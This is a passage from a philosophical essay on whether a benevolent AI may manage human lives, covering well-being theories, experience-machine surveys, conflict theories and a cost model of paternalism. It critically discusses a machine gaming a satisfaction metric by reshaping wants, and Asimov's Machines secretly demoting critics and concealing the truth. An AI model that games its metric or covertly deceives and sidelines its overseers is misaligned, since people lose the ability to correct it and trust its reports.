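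The term "objective list" comes from the English philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine that followed such a list could push Tomas back to his desk on a day when he would rather be in the garden, which is hard paternalism about ends. It could not replace his friendships with a pleasant drug, even if he asked. What the machine could do depends mostly on what is on the list and how much weight each entry gets, especially self-direction.

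Aristotle gave a reason for putting things on the list. He thought that people flourish by exercising the capacities that make us human, especially reason and good character, and by doing so well over a whole life. Because flourishing is an activity, a machine cannot do it for Tomas, just as it cannot exercise for him. The superior book would give Sund a better history, but it would not help Tomas as a historian. However, Aristotle also wanted laws to train citizens in good habits. An Aristotelian machine might therefore act like a strict schoolmaster, setting tasks and correcting vices, but it would have to let people deliberate for themselves.

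The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this tradition into something closer to a constitution, with a list of ten "capabilities", or real opportunities to do and be certain things. They are living a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, thought and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation, play, living with concern for other species, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and then to let adults decide whether and how to use them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting has the option to eat. A machine following Nussbaum's theory would be allowed to build clinics and schools that nobody had requested and to stop one neighbour assaulting another, but not to make Tomas attend the clinic. Because the list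 includes political participation, a machine that fed, taught and healed everyone but gave them no say in government would still fall short of her standard.

In psychology, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, and do worse when their surroundings deny them any of these. Autonomy here means acting willingly, for reasons one endorses, so Tomas can be autonomous while following his doctor's orders. Competence means feeling effective at something, and relatedness means caring for others and feeling cared for in return. An AI guided by this theory would explain its decisions, offer real options, and find Tomas problems hard enough to be interesting. It would avoid threats and controlling rewards. Unlike the philosophers' theories, this one makes predictions that experiments can check. But researchers usually measure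 the three needs by asking people how they feel. This leaves a gap in the theory that matters for AI, because people living under Tegmark's hidden "protector god", which keeps them feeling in control while it arranges their lives, could score very well.

### When the machine shapes the wants

Adaptive preferences are wants that have changed to fit a person's circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster explained them using Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who spent years carrying bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and did not protest, because that was how things were. If we judged Jayamma's situation only by whether she complained, we would find nothing wrong with it.

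Judging a managing machine by how well it satisfies people's wants is circular, because the machine can change those wants. Suppose its designers score it by the share of people's wants that are satisfied. Tomas has ten wants, of which six are satisfied, so the score is 60 per cent. The machine can reach 100 per cent by satisfying the other four or by getting rid of them, and getting rid of them may be much easier. If the designers instead count the number of satisfied wants, the machine can raise its score by creating new ones that are easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user with a strong craving every morning, along with a lifetime's free supply. The addict gets what he wants every day for the rest of his life, but it is hard to believe that this makes his life a good one.

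The obvious fix is to judge the machine by what people wanted before it arrived, but those wants may have adapted to poverty, as Jayamma's did, and people born later had no wants before it arrived. Another fix is to discount a want if the person would reject it on learning how she came by it. This test excludes wants produced by secret conditioning. It also rightly counts the wants of a nun, which fit her narrow circumstances, because she chose those circumstances knowingly. The test fails if the machine has also taught people to approve of conditioning.

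Nussbaum's approach avoids this circularity by assessing what people are able to do, such as read, vote or leave, instead of how satisfied they are. If an AI makes people content to stay behind a closed border, they are still unable to leave. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which abilities to assess, and will sometimes give a low rating to an arrangement that the people in it sincerely prefer. This seems acceptable when the AI being assessed can also influence people's minds, provided that somebody other than the AI does the assessing.

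### The experience machine

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, devised the most famous test of hedonism, the view that pleasure is all that matters for your own good, in 1974 and revised it in 1989. In the later version, friendly beings from another galaxy offer you a machine that gives you any experiences you like, such as the experience of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You choose the programme, plug in for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. If hedonism is true, you should accept.

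Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In August 2012 Dan Weijers, then at Victoria University of Wellington, gave the original version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that 66 of them, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. Philosophers had long treated this reaction as close to a refutation of hedonism. The careful form of the argument is that people care about living in reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it is good for them. A majority preference alone wouldn't show this, since most people also care about wealth, yet nobody concludes that those who don't are making a mistake.

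There are rival explanations for why people refuse the machine. About a third of the students who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine might not work. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. The most discussed rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

Felipe De Brigard tested the experience machine thought experiment by reversing it. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. This fell to 13 per cent when he told them they were really inmates of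 a maximum security prison, and was only 50 per cent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another version, which warned that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, virtual or not. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends that view, adding risk aversion as a further influence and pointing to people who find fulfilment in online worlds like Second Life. The Monaco result is striking because a person who valued both reality and pleasure would presumably have chosen to leave the machine. But the groups were tiny, and the 13 per cent who chose prison were three students out of 24. De Brigard also never gave Nozick's own version to the same students, so their answers to the two versions can't be compared. Rowland (2017)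 points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story also reverses the bias, since the machine is now the status quo.

Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In his version, a stranger called Boris learns he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching regularly without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asks readers which option would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. Of 77 students, 55 per cent chose the machine.

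That is far from the 16 per cent who would plug in themselves, but status quo bias seems to account for only part of the difference. In an earlier round in 2011, Weijers compared the story of Boris's divided life with one in which a stranger was simply offered a place in a machine. Support for the machine was 48 per cent with the simple offer and 60 per cent with the divided life, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So perhaps a third of the overall difference comes from neutralising status quo bias, and the rest from asking about somebody else and ruling out irrelevant worries.

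In the 2011 wording, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in the 2012 wording they only felt as if they did. Support for the machine fell from 60 to 55 per cent, a difference small enough to be noise between two groups of students. If real autonomy mattered a great deal to them, support would probably have fallen further.

Rowland's main objection is that Boris's two lives are not equally pleasant. Someone who thinks that reality is good for us, but that a lot of pleasure is better, will send Boris to the machine without being a hedonist. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the study because it didn't offer the option "equally good", the answer a hedonist would give. That seems too harsh, because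 Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better reply is that a person who is almost certain of hedonism would still pick reality, just in case, if they lose no pleasure by it. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

Much of that weight may come from attachment to other people. Basil Smith, another critic, argued that De Brigard's students were sensibly holding on to things they valued, such as friends and familiar places, and that this is not a bias. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, followed this up with a scenario in which each machine serves one person. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent said accepting a place would be best for them. He then asked another 101 to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact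 again. The share rose to 68 per cent, even though the "family" inside would be a simulation.

A machine that managed people could adjust their moods instead of putting them in a tank, and people seem to mind that less. When the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, the share in favour rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Their participants were choosing for themselves, however, which is very different from being given the pill without consent.

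These studies are more useful for deciding how to consult people than for judging whether hedonism is true. People asked after thirty years whether they want to end a machine's rule would be in the position of De Brigard's students, because their lives and friendships would have grown up inside the arrangement. Many would vote to keep it, partly out of inertia and partly out of a reasonable attachment to what they had. Neither motive would show that they had been right to enter the arrangement.

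### Kind machines in fiction

Novelists have been thinking about rule by benevolent machines for much longer than AI companies have. Their stories can show what readers value, since a reader who recoils from a world without war, hunger or disease must care about something else that it lacks. They can also show whether an ideal is coherent, by describing a situation where its rules fail. But stories aren't evidence of what would happen in reality, because their writers choose the outcomes.

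Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a good example of how a rule can fail. Robots called humanoids arrive in an American town with instructions "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". When somebody wants to do something risky, serving them conflicts with guarding them, and the humanoids always choose guarding. They take over the work, then forbid any activity in which a person might get hurt. They perform brain surgery on people who remain miserable. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a terrible war and has been trying to destroy them. They operate on him too, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of why he objected.

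A hedonist has to say that the operation did Sledge good. Nussbaum would say that he has kept his life and health but lost most of the other capabilities. The story also shows a problem with using satisfaction to measure well-being. Its main character, Underhill, sees what has happened to Sledge and hastily assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. Nobody's report of happiness can then be trusted, because people have either been altered to be content or are afraid that they will be. The same problem arises under any ruler who treats unhappiness as a fault to repair, whether or not real machines turn out like Williamson's.

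In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), the machine is honest and the losses are subtler. A married man wakes to learn that a superintelligence has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus. It has made each of them a new partner, better suited to them than any human could be, because it calculates that they will be happier this way. It may well be right, but he still wants his wife. Weijers found the same kind of attachment in his survey, to particular people whom a better substitute does not replace. Yudkowsky meant the story's world as a near miss, in which the designers got a great deal right. In the comments he said that he would probably still press a button to swap the present world for it, since people are dying in this one.

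The story belongs to a series of posts on fun theory, his name for the study of what kind of life would stay worth living for a very long time. His answers include challenges that keep changing, things people accomplish by their own strength, and improvements that arrive gradually, so that people always have something good to look forward to. A machine that delivered every benefit at once would take that anticipation away.

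Yudkowsky also used the series to criticise the Culture, the attractive machine-run society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Vast AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats where people live. There is no money and hardly any law. People change sex, take drugs from their own glands, throw parties and are free to leave the Culture. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him to make sure he doesn't kill again. This protects other people, so it isn't paternalism. The Culture does very well on most of the theories above, but Yudkowsky complained that the Minds do everything that matters, which leaves the humans as minor characters in their own civilisation.

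In Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture wants a bored champion game player, Gurgeh, to compete in a distant empire, and a drone blackmails him into it. The scheme serves foreign policy, so it isn't paternalism. But Gurgeh lives in an exceptionally free society and still does not find out how far the machines have steered him. Freedom there depends on the Minds' restraint, which citizens have no way to verify.

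### Purpose when nobody needs the work done

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether hobbies are enough for a good life, as they seem to be for the Culture's humans. He imagines a world where technology has matured, politics has gone well and machines can do every job better than people. People could fill the time they once spent on paid work with leisure, but leisure would lose its practical purpose too, which is the deeper problem. They wouldn't need to go to the gym if a pill kept them fit, or to go shopping if an AI knew their taste better than they did. Even parents might wonder whether a machine would take better care of their children.

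Bostrom replies that life could still contain enormous pleasure and rich experiences of beauty and understanding. People could do things for the sake of doing them. They could also adopt artificial purposes, like a climber who chooses to climb a mountain when a helicopter could take them to the top. Some purposes would also remain because other people or traditions make them matter, such as visiting a grandmother who wants to see you rather than a robot.

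If Tomas is writing his book so that a good history of the flood will exist, the machine has made him redundant. But if he wants the story told by someone from Sund who remembers the flood, only someone like him can do it. People's sense of purpose may therefore depend largely on goals that include the person who pursues them. Such goals are common, but it is unclear whether they are enough for a whole life, particularly for people who took pride in being useful. If a machine noticed that these people lacked direction, it might start assigning them purposes, which would mean managing them again.

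James Pethokoukis quotes an economics paper that describes the loss of work as a loss of recognition. Work has given people the sense that others would miss them, and if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse. Once AI does everything, the paper argues, "we would not be missed." This is true of the economy but much less true of families. In self-determination theory's terms, losing work threatens competence more directly than relatedness.

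Versailles gives a historical, rather than fictional, glimpse of people who had plenty and no need to work. In *Blahtopias*, Brennan (2026) worries about AI futures that are not dystopias but "just kind of blah", and quotes the writer Clara Collier on the duke of Saint-Simon, who lived at the most brilliant court in Europe and spent much of his life litigating over heraldic emblems and who could wear which hat. But the court was organised around rank and the king controlled the honours, so hierarchy may explain the pettiness as much as idleness does.

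Ezra Klein separates wealth from control in a thought experiment for the *New York Times*. Americans can press a red button that makes China the supreme power, far ahead in technology and beyond their understanding. In return they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy, drugs for low mood and machines to do their work, but they can never take back control. Klein argues that AI's optimists are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place. A hedonist should press the button if the promises are reliable, but Nussbaum should refuse, at least if losing control means losing a political voice. Because the example involves national rivalry, people could also refuse for reasons unrelated to self-government.

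The journalist Kelsey Piper started an argument in late 2026 with an essay called "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" She finds the future bleak even if AI goes well and makes everyone fantastically rich. Futurists, she writes, envision an economy that grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold but leaves most people with little to look forward to. She thinks we could instead build a world that people are "actively eager to live in", rather than one they are unhappily resigned to. The commentator Richard Hanania, who admires her journalism, replied in November that the essay had annoyed him. He summarized her view as the claim that unimaginable prosperity "might kind of suck". Polling suggests that others share her doubts. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's AI utopias appealing.

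Hanania's summary makes it sound as though Piper would turn the money down. In the passage he quotes, she complains only that a civilisation with such powers could aim higher. Someone could agree with her and still think the rich world far better than ours, as Yudkowsky thought of his failed utopia. Even a hedonist has reason to take her complaint seriously, because people who are unhappily resigned are unhappy. The hedonist's machine could remove the resignation directly, as the humanoids removed Sledge's. But Piper is asking for a world that gives people reasons to be eager. To provide that, the machine would have to leave them something to do.

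## Theories of conflict and what a peacekeeping machine assumes

A machine that keeps the peace has to work from some idea of why people fight, even if its designers never wrote one down. If people fight because nobody stops them, the machine should stop them, but stopping them by force may make things worse if they fight because others have humiliated them. Philosophers and social scientists have offered at least five influential accounts of conflict, and each would require a different kind of machine.

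### The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict"

The fullest picture of machines that quietly remove conflict is "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In 2052 the Earth has four Regions, and a giant computer called a Machine plans the economy of each. Asimov's robots all obey a First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. War, famine and unemployment have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, believes that people follow the Machines' advice freely, because they know it is wise.

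Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at a mercury mine in Spain. Byerley's experts assure him that the Machines cannot be wrong, but also that no human could check them. When he asks a Machine to explain the surplus steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who complain that the Machines are destroying human initiative. Its members turn up at one trouble spot after another, and Byerley plans to outlaw the Society.

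Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks instead that the Machines caused the errors deliberately. She argues that disobeying them achieves nothing, because they learn how far each executive tends to depart from their advice and adjust it to compensate. She believes they now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, and are easing their opponents out of positions of influence.

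The opponents lose their posts but are not killed. Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant until the Machine, without warning him to modernise, allowed a more efficient one to open in the same city. He now works for his competitor, with less pay and responsibility. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, had to answer for a cave-in. He swore that the Machine had given him different figures the first time, but his superiors believed the Machine. They offered him a junior post, and he resigned. The firm that ran the mercury mine is selling it.

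The public learns none of this because, according to Calvin, the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the Machines cannot allow. This silence is paternalism towards the whole human race, whereas Villafranca's demotion is not paternalism towards him, since it is meant to protect everybody else. Calvin even supposes that the Machines might be steering humanity towards a pastoral life or a caste system without telling anyone, if that would be best.

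She admits that her theory is a guess. Nobody in the story can test it, because a broken Machine could have given Byerley the same answer. She also tells him that humanity never controlled its future, having always been at the mercy of weather, war and economic forces. That is partly true, but in her theory the Machines single out their critics for demotion, which the weather does not do.

### Hobbes and the common power

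Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, traced quarrels to three causes. People compete for things they cannot share, attack first because they distrust one another, and fight for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of friends. Promises do not solve the problem, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will follow. Hobbes proposed that everyone hand over the right to govern themselves to one ruler or assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same. The ruler would then punish people heavily enough that nobody would gain by breaking an agreement.

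A Hobbesian machine would be strong, visible and permanent. It would enforce contracts and disarm feuding families, but it would not need anyone to like their neighbours. Its designers would not count on prosperity to keep people quiet, because Hobbes thought people are most troublesome when they are at ease and have time to show off their wisdom by trying to control the government. Asimov's Machines, by contrast, have no police and rely on abundance and their control of the economy.

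The argument changes when the ruler is a machine, because Hobbes's sovereign depends on its subjects for its strength and a robot army would end that dependence, as Alexander warned. Hobbes might not have objected, since he also accepted conquest as a route to sovereignty. If several countries each had such a machine, the machines would keep weapons aimed at one another, as kings did in his day.

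If people can keep the peace through their own customs, they will have given up self-government for nothing. Hobbes pointed out that people lock their doors at night and their chests even at home, and that countries which used to be peaceful fall into civil war. This shows that people fear one another, but not that only an irresistible ruler can calm that fear. And if people fight mainly because others have humiliated them, punishment may humiliate them further and lead to more fighting.

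### Burton's needs that nobody can bargain away

John Burton, an Australian diplomat who became a conflict researcher, thought that humiliation of this kind lies behind most serious conflict. In *Conflict Resolution*, he reserves the word "disputes" for quarrels over material things, which people can settle by bargaining. "Conflicts" arise when institutions frustrate human needs such as identity, recognition and security, which cannot be bargained over in the same way. Unemployment benefit does not give a young person a place in society, and a vote does not make up for an ethnic minority's loss of identity. Workers may strike for higher pay when they really resent how managers treat them. Burton believed threats cannot deter people who are fighting for such needs, which is how small nations have defeated great powers. But he was also hopeful, because recognition, unlike land, is not in short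 supply.

His machine would be more of an investigator and reformer than a police officer. It would look for the need behind each demand and change whatever institution was frustrating that need, perhaps by giving workers a role in decisions or a minority control of its own affairs. Between Harle and Sund, it would probably start with the apology and deal with the water later.

This machine could easily become paternalist. If a union asks for 5 per cent and the machine diagnoses a need for respect, the workers may get a consultation scheme instead of the money they wanted. The diagnosis would also be hard to disprove, because the machine could blame any failure on a deeper need that it had not yet met. Burton himself said that his theory might be false, and that if aggression is inborn, societies will have to rely on coercion. A machine built on his theory would do badly against people who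 simply wanted their neighbours' land, because they could take it while the machine was still reforming institutions.

Other critics say that many conflicts involve both needs and material interests. Israelis and Palestinians both need security and recognition, but they also want some of the same territory, so meeting those needs would not end the conflict. Recognition can also be scarce. If two groups each want the world to acknowledge them as the sole rightful owners of a shrine, one must be disappointed. A machine also cannot supply every kind of recognition, because an apology it wrote and sent on Harle's behalf would not come from Harle.

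*Puzzles, Problems and Provention*, a later assessment of Burton's work, calls his needs theory controversial and finds that recent research on conflict rarely mentions it, although his general ideas survive in work on conflict prevention and human security.

### Simmel and Coser on what conflict does for a group

Hobbes and Burton both treat conflict as something to get rid of, but the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Conflict* that it is a kind of social bond, and that the opposite of a relationship is indifference. In his view, we can live with overbearing or tactless people because being able to resist them, sometimes only in our heads, keeps us from feeling completely crushed. Even enemies have something in common once they accept a limit on violence. Simmel cites Immanuel Kant's argument that a war without such a limit must become a war of extermination, because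 neither side could trust the other enough to make peace.

In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, the American sociologist Lewis Coser (1956) developed these ideas into a theory of groups. He explains that a conflict can reveal that the rules no longer suit the people who live under them. It also shows how strong each side is, which lets them settle on new terms. Close-knit groups tend to suppress quarrels, so resentment builds up, and when a quarrel finally breaks out, all the old grievances come out too. Looser societies are safer because they have many conflicts that cut across each other. Two neighbours fighting over a parking space may belong to the same union, so neither can treat the other as an enemy in everything. But Coser held that conflict helps only if the two sides still share the basic values on which their relationship rests.

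A machine that followed Coser would keep conflicts small, numerous and out in the open. It would be wary of what he called safety valves, which let people release tension without changing what caused it. A landlord's chatbot is a safety valve if it calms tenants with kind replies while their boiler stays broken, whereas Coser's machine would send someone to fix the boiler. It would also have treated the Society for Humanity's complaints as information about what people were missing in a planned economy, instead of demoting the people who complained, as Asimov's Machines did.

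Analysing people's complaints with a machine could reveal what is wrong without a fight, and the machine could also predict who would win a strike. But the prediction could replace the strike only if both sides believed it, and a union that expects to win will not give in just because a computer predicts it will lose. If people did trust such forecasts, Coser's case for letting them fight would be much weaker.

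If Coser is wrong, a machine that follows his theory will let feuds continue even when nobody learns anything from them. Even if he is right, the machine may not detect that two sides no longer share basic values until they have already split. His theory is also easier to apply in hindsight, because one can nearly always find some useful function for a conflict that a society survived.

### Christie on who owns a dispute

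In *Conflicts as Property*, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie (1977) was more interested in whom conflict belongs to than in what it does for society. He argued that lawyers and other professionals steal conflicts from the people involved. In a criminal trial, the state takes the victim's place and lawyers decide which facts are relevant. The victim, already harmed by the offender, also loses the chance to confront the offender and help decide what should happen. The neighbours lose an occasion to argue about what their rules mean. Christie wanted local courts run by ordinary people and centred on the victim's situation.

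A machine that respected this would supply facts, arrange a place to meet, keep everyone safe and give no verdict. But a cheap, always available mediator could steal far more conflicts from the people involved than lawyers ever did, because people would bring it quarrels too small for a lawyer. Two flatmates arguing about the washing-up might each ask an AI to write their next message, and end up with an agreement that neither had argued for. A hearing can also bring out information, as Villafranca's case shows. His claim that the Machine had changed its figures was the best clue anyone had to what the Machines were doing, but nobody investigated it because the Machine had already given its answer.

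But a machine that hands conflicts back risks leaving weak people to face strong ones. Supporters of restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together to discuss the harm and how to repair it, have long used Christie's argument to justify it. Wood and Suzuki (2020), in *Are Conflicts Property?*, suggest that in most English-speaking jurisdictions these meetings have many of the faults Christie found in the courts. They also see little evidence that restorative justice lets people own their conflicts without reproducing existing inequalities. This criticism counts more against the practice than the ideal, but a machine would have to work among the same inequalities. If a tenant is in dispute with a landlord who can evict her, leaving the two of them to settle it mostly gives the landlord control over the outcome.

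### Mouffe's lasting adversaries

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) thinks some conflicts should never end. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, she distinguishes an enemy, whom we want to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we accept. Adversaries in a democracy all believe in liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. Mouffe thinks reasoning cannot settle this disagreement, so every consensus excludes somebody. In her view, politics should turn enemies into adversaries without expecting them to agree. She predicts that if parties stop offering real alternatives, people will first lose interest and then rally around identities and causes that democratic politics cannot handle.

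Burton wanted nearly the reverse. In *Conflict Provention as a Political System*, he uses "provention" to mean preventing conflict by removing its causes, and proposes an alternative to the adversarial procedures of Western law and politics. In Burton's view, a machine that searched for the unmet need behind every party's programme would be helping people, but Mouffe would probably say that it was taking the politics out of their disagreements.

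A machine based on Mouffe's theory would protect the opposition's right to speak, organise and win, and would publish the losing side's reasons next to every decision. It would never present a policy as simply the rational one, because Mouffe thinks that whoever closes a debate has excluded other possibilities and should take responsibility for excluding them. This is a problem for AI government in general, since much of its appeal is that a machine could work out the right answer.

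Some disagreements do have right answers, such as whether a dam will hold, and a machine that treated them as clashes of values would mislead people. Defenders of deliberative democracy, who think citizens can reach reasoned agreement under fair conditions, also object that if every consensus is just a temporary victory for somebody's power, Mouffe has no basis for preferring a fair consensus to an unfair one.

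In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, people who reject the shared rules of democracy remain enemies rather than adversaries and cannot take part, so somebody has to decide who they are. Asimov's Machines apparently treat the Society for Humanity as an enemy in this sense, although membership is legal and Byerley therefore has to propose a new ban.

### The case for leaving people something to fight about

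If conflict does people good, perhaps a machine should permit struggle, or even stage it. Hobbes held one premise of this argument, though not its conclusion. He thought happiness consists in continually moving from one desire to the next, and that a person with no desires left is no more alive than one whose senses have stopped. Simmel thought a perfectly harmonious group would have no real life. In Asimov's story, Madame Szegeczowska, who administers Europe, compares its peace under the Machines to that of Greece under Rome, which she calls restful but "a sort of death".

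None of this shows that people need opponents. Hobbes's restless person needs something further to want, which could be a mountain to climb. Simmel argues that people need to be able to resist whoever is oppressing them. That is a reason for a machine to permit opposition, including to itself, but not to supply enemies to people who have none.

Staging is much harder to defend. A staged conflict has no real demand behind it, so at best it works as one of Coser's safety valves. If the machine keeps the staging secret, it deceives people about who is against them and why, and it chooses who will get hurt. Rulers also have bad reasons to stage conflict. Simmel noted that hostility between India's castes kept the boundaries between them firm, and that people might deliberately promote such hostility to preserve the existing order. If the machine is open about the staging, the conflict becomes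 a game, like the match between Harle and Sund, and people already organise games themselves.

### Who pays for useful conflict

People who praise conflict seldom suffer its harms. Simmel observed that enmity gives each caste its position, but this does not benefit the caste at the bottom. Coser mostly asked what conflict does for the social structure, which can benefit from a strike that ruins the strikers. Ching Hso-lin, Asimov's official in charge of the Eastern Region, had a great-grandfather who died in the Japanese invasion of China, mourned only by his children. It would be hard to persuade Ching that humanity lost something valuable when war ended.

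The usual reply is to defend only non-violent conflict. Mouffe does this by definition, since nobody tries to destroy an adversary, and Coser's favourable examples depend on the two sides still having a relationship worth keeping. The reply deals with war, and it also makes the theories easier to combine. A machine could prevent violence, as Hobbes wanted, and leave people free to oppose each other in every other way. Weaker people could then stand up to stronger ones without fear of a beating. (Burton would doubt that threats alone could keep the violence out.)

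But people in non-violent conflicts pay legal fees and lose wages, sleep and sometimes years of their lives, and the poorer side usually runs out of money first. A machine that let such conflicts continue for the good of society would impose these burdens on the people involved. Anyone who defends this arrangement should at least say who will pay, for instance through legal aid or a strike fund.

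### Predictions that separate the theories

Researchers cannot test these theories on a whole society under AI rule, but they could test parts of them on small groups that share money, work or space. In a laboratory, destroying another player's winnings can stand in for violence, although it is a weak substitute. The theories differ on at least six points:

1. **Switching off the enforcer.** A machine fines anyone who attacks, and halfway through the experiment it stops. Hobbes would expect attacks to return quickly in every group. Burton would expect peace to last in groups whose members had gained a secure and recognised role.
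2. **Penalties and acknowledgement.** One player insults another, who can retaliate. If Hobbes is right, a large enough fine will prevent retaliation. If Burton is right, fines will do little, and an acknowledgement of the wrong will achieve what a cash payment cannot.
3. **Silencing complaints.** Coser would expect groups that cannot complain to quarrel less often but more fiercely, to bring up old grievances when they do, and to be slower to change their rules when circumstances change. If they stay calm and adapt just as fast, he is wrong about the warning signal.
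4. **The same terms from a different source.** Some pairs negotiate a settlement, and a machine imposes identical terms on other pairs. Christie's argument implies that the negotiators will understand each other's reasons better, and perhaps keep to the terms longer. Giving one side more bargaining power would show how much the weaker side loses when nobody intervenes.
5. **Consensus and open opposition.** In some groups a machine drafts a single statement for everyone to accept. In others, rival programmes compete and the losers can try again. Mouffe would expect the consensus groups to take part less and to grow more hostile to the whole arrangement, but probably only after months.
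6. **Rivals and mountains.** Comfortable people with little to do can choose a human opponent, a hard task of their own, or neither. If they need conflict itself, the hard task will not satisfy them for long. If it does satisfy them, a machine could give them plenty to strive for without giving them anyone to fight.

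## Arguments over whether a wise and kind machine may rule

Suppose a machine has the right theories of why people fight and what makes a life good, and wants the best for everybody in Harle and Sund. Its supporters would still have to show that it knows better than the people it manages, by enough to justify taking away their choices, and that knowing better gives it a right to rule.

### How much better the machine would have to know

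Mill's first argument against paternalism was that people know their own circumstances better than outsiders do, and care about them more. He added in *On Liberty* that outsiders work from general rules, which may be wrong or may not suit the particular case.

A very capable machine would weaken these arguments. It could treat each person individually, and its designers might manage to make it care. It could also learn much about people's circumstances by reading their messages and medical records, though this would reduce their privacy. But choosing helps form preferences. Tomas, the retired teacher in Sund, may come to love living near his daughter partly because he decided to move there, and no record of his past contains that preference.

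A simple model, which is only an illustration, helps to separate what matters here. Let p be the probability that a person chooses wrongly, q the probability that the machine does, L the loss from a wrong choice, and a the loss from having someone else choose, however well the choice turns out. If Tomas decides for himself, his expected loss is pL. If the machine decides, it is qL + a. The machine therefore helps him only if

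(p − q)L > a

If Tomas errs with probability p = 0.3, the machine errs with probability q = 0.1, and a mistake does L = 10 units of harm, then his own mistakes would do him 3 units of harm on average and the machine's would do him 1. The machine's better judgement therefore prevents 2 units of harm. If losing the choice does him a = 1 unit of harm, he is better off by 1. If a = 3, he is worse off by 1, although the machine is just as wise as before. The value of a may be close to zero when he is choosing a pension fund, but it may exceed any harm that better judgement could prevent when he is choosing a wife.

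This comparison makes the machine look better than it should, because the usual alternative to giving orders is giving advice. Suppose advice would cut Tomas's error rate from 0.3 to 0.15 without taking away any of his freedom. He would gain 1.5, more than the 1 he gains from an order when a = 1. With these numbers, an order beats advice only if a is below 0.5. The case for compulsion is therefore strongest for people who will not listen to good advice, but they may well also resent compulsion the most.

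The model also treats people one at a time. If a thousand people each have a 0.3 chance of making a mistake, independently of one another, they will make about 300 mistakes, and almost never more than 350. A single machine that applies one judgement to all of them will make no mistakes nine times out of ten and a thousand mistakes one time in ten. It averages 100 mistakes to their 300. But a region that can usually feed itself when three farmers in ten plant the wrong crop may starve when they all do. With a = 1, the machine loses its advantage if a thousand simultaneous mistakes do more than twice as much damage as a thousand separate ones.

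The value of p would also change over time. Mill thought that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. If he was right, people would choose worse after twenty years under the machine's rule, and it could then correctly say that they were unfit to choose for themselves.

Somebody also has to count the errors. A wrong drug dose makes a patient ill, but no comparable result shows whether Tomas should have moved. If the machine counts every departure from its own idea of the good as an error, q is zero by definition and the formula is no longer a test.

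A remaining problem is that the model treats the loss of choice as one more harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Mill himself thought it mattered more than that. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, try court cases and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace the men and women of his day with them. He cared about what sort of people they were as well as what they did. Other philosophers object that the model addresses the wrong question, because it calculates whether an order would benefit Tomas but not whether anyone has the right to give it.

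### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund examines the argument for rule by the wise. It has three parts: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than the rest which these are, and those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts the first two but rejects the third. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a dietitian may know what a man should eat, but she has no right to make him eat it.

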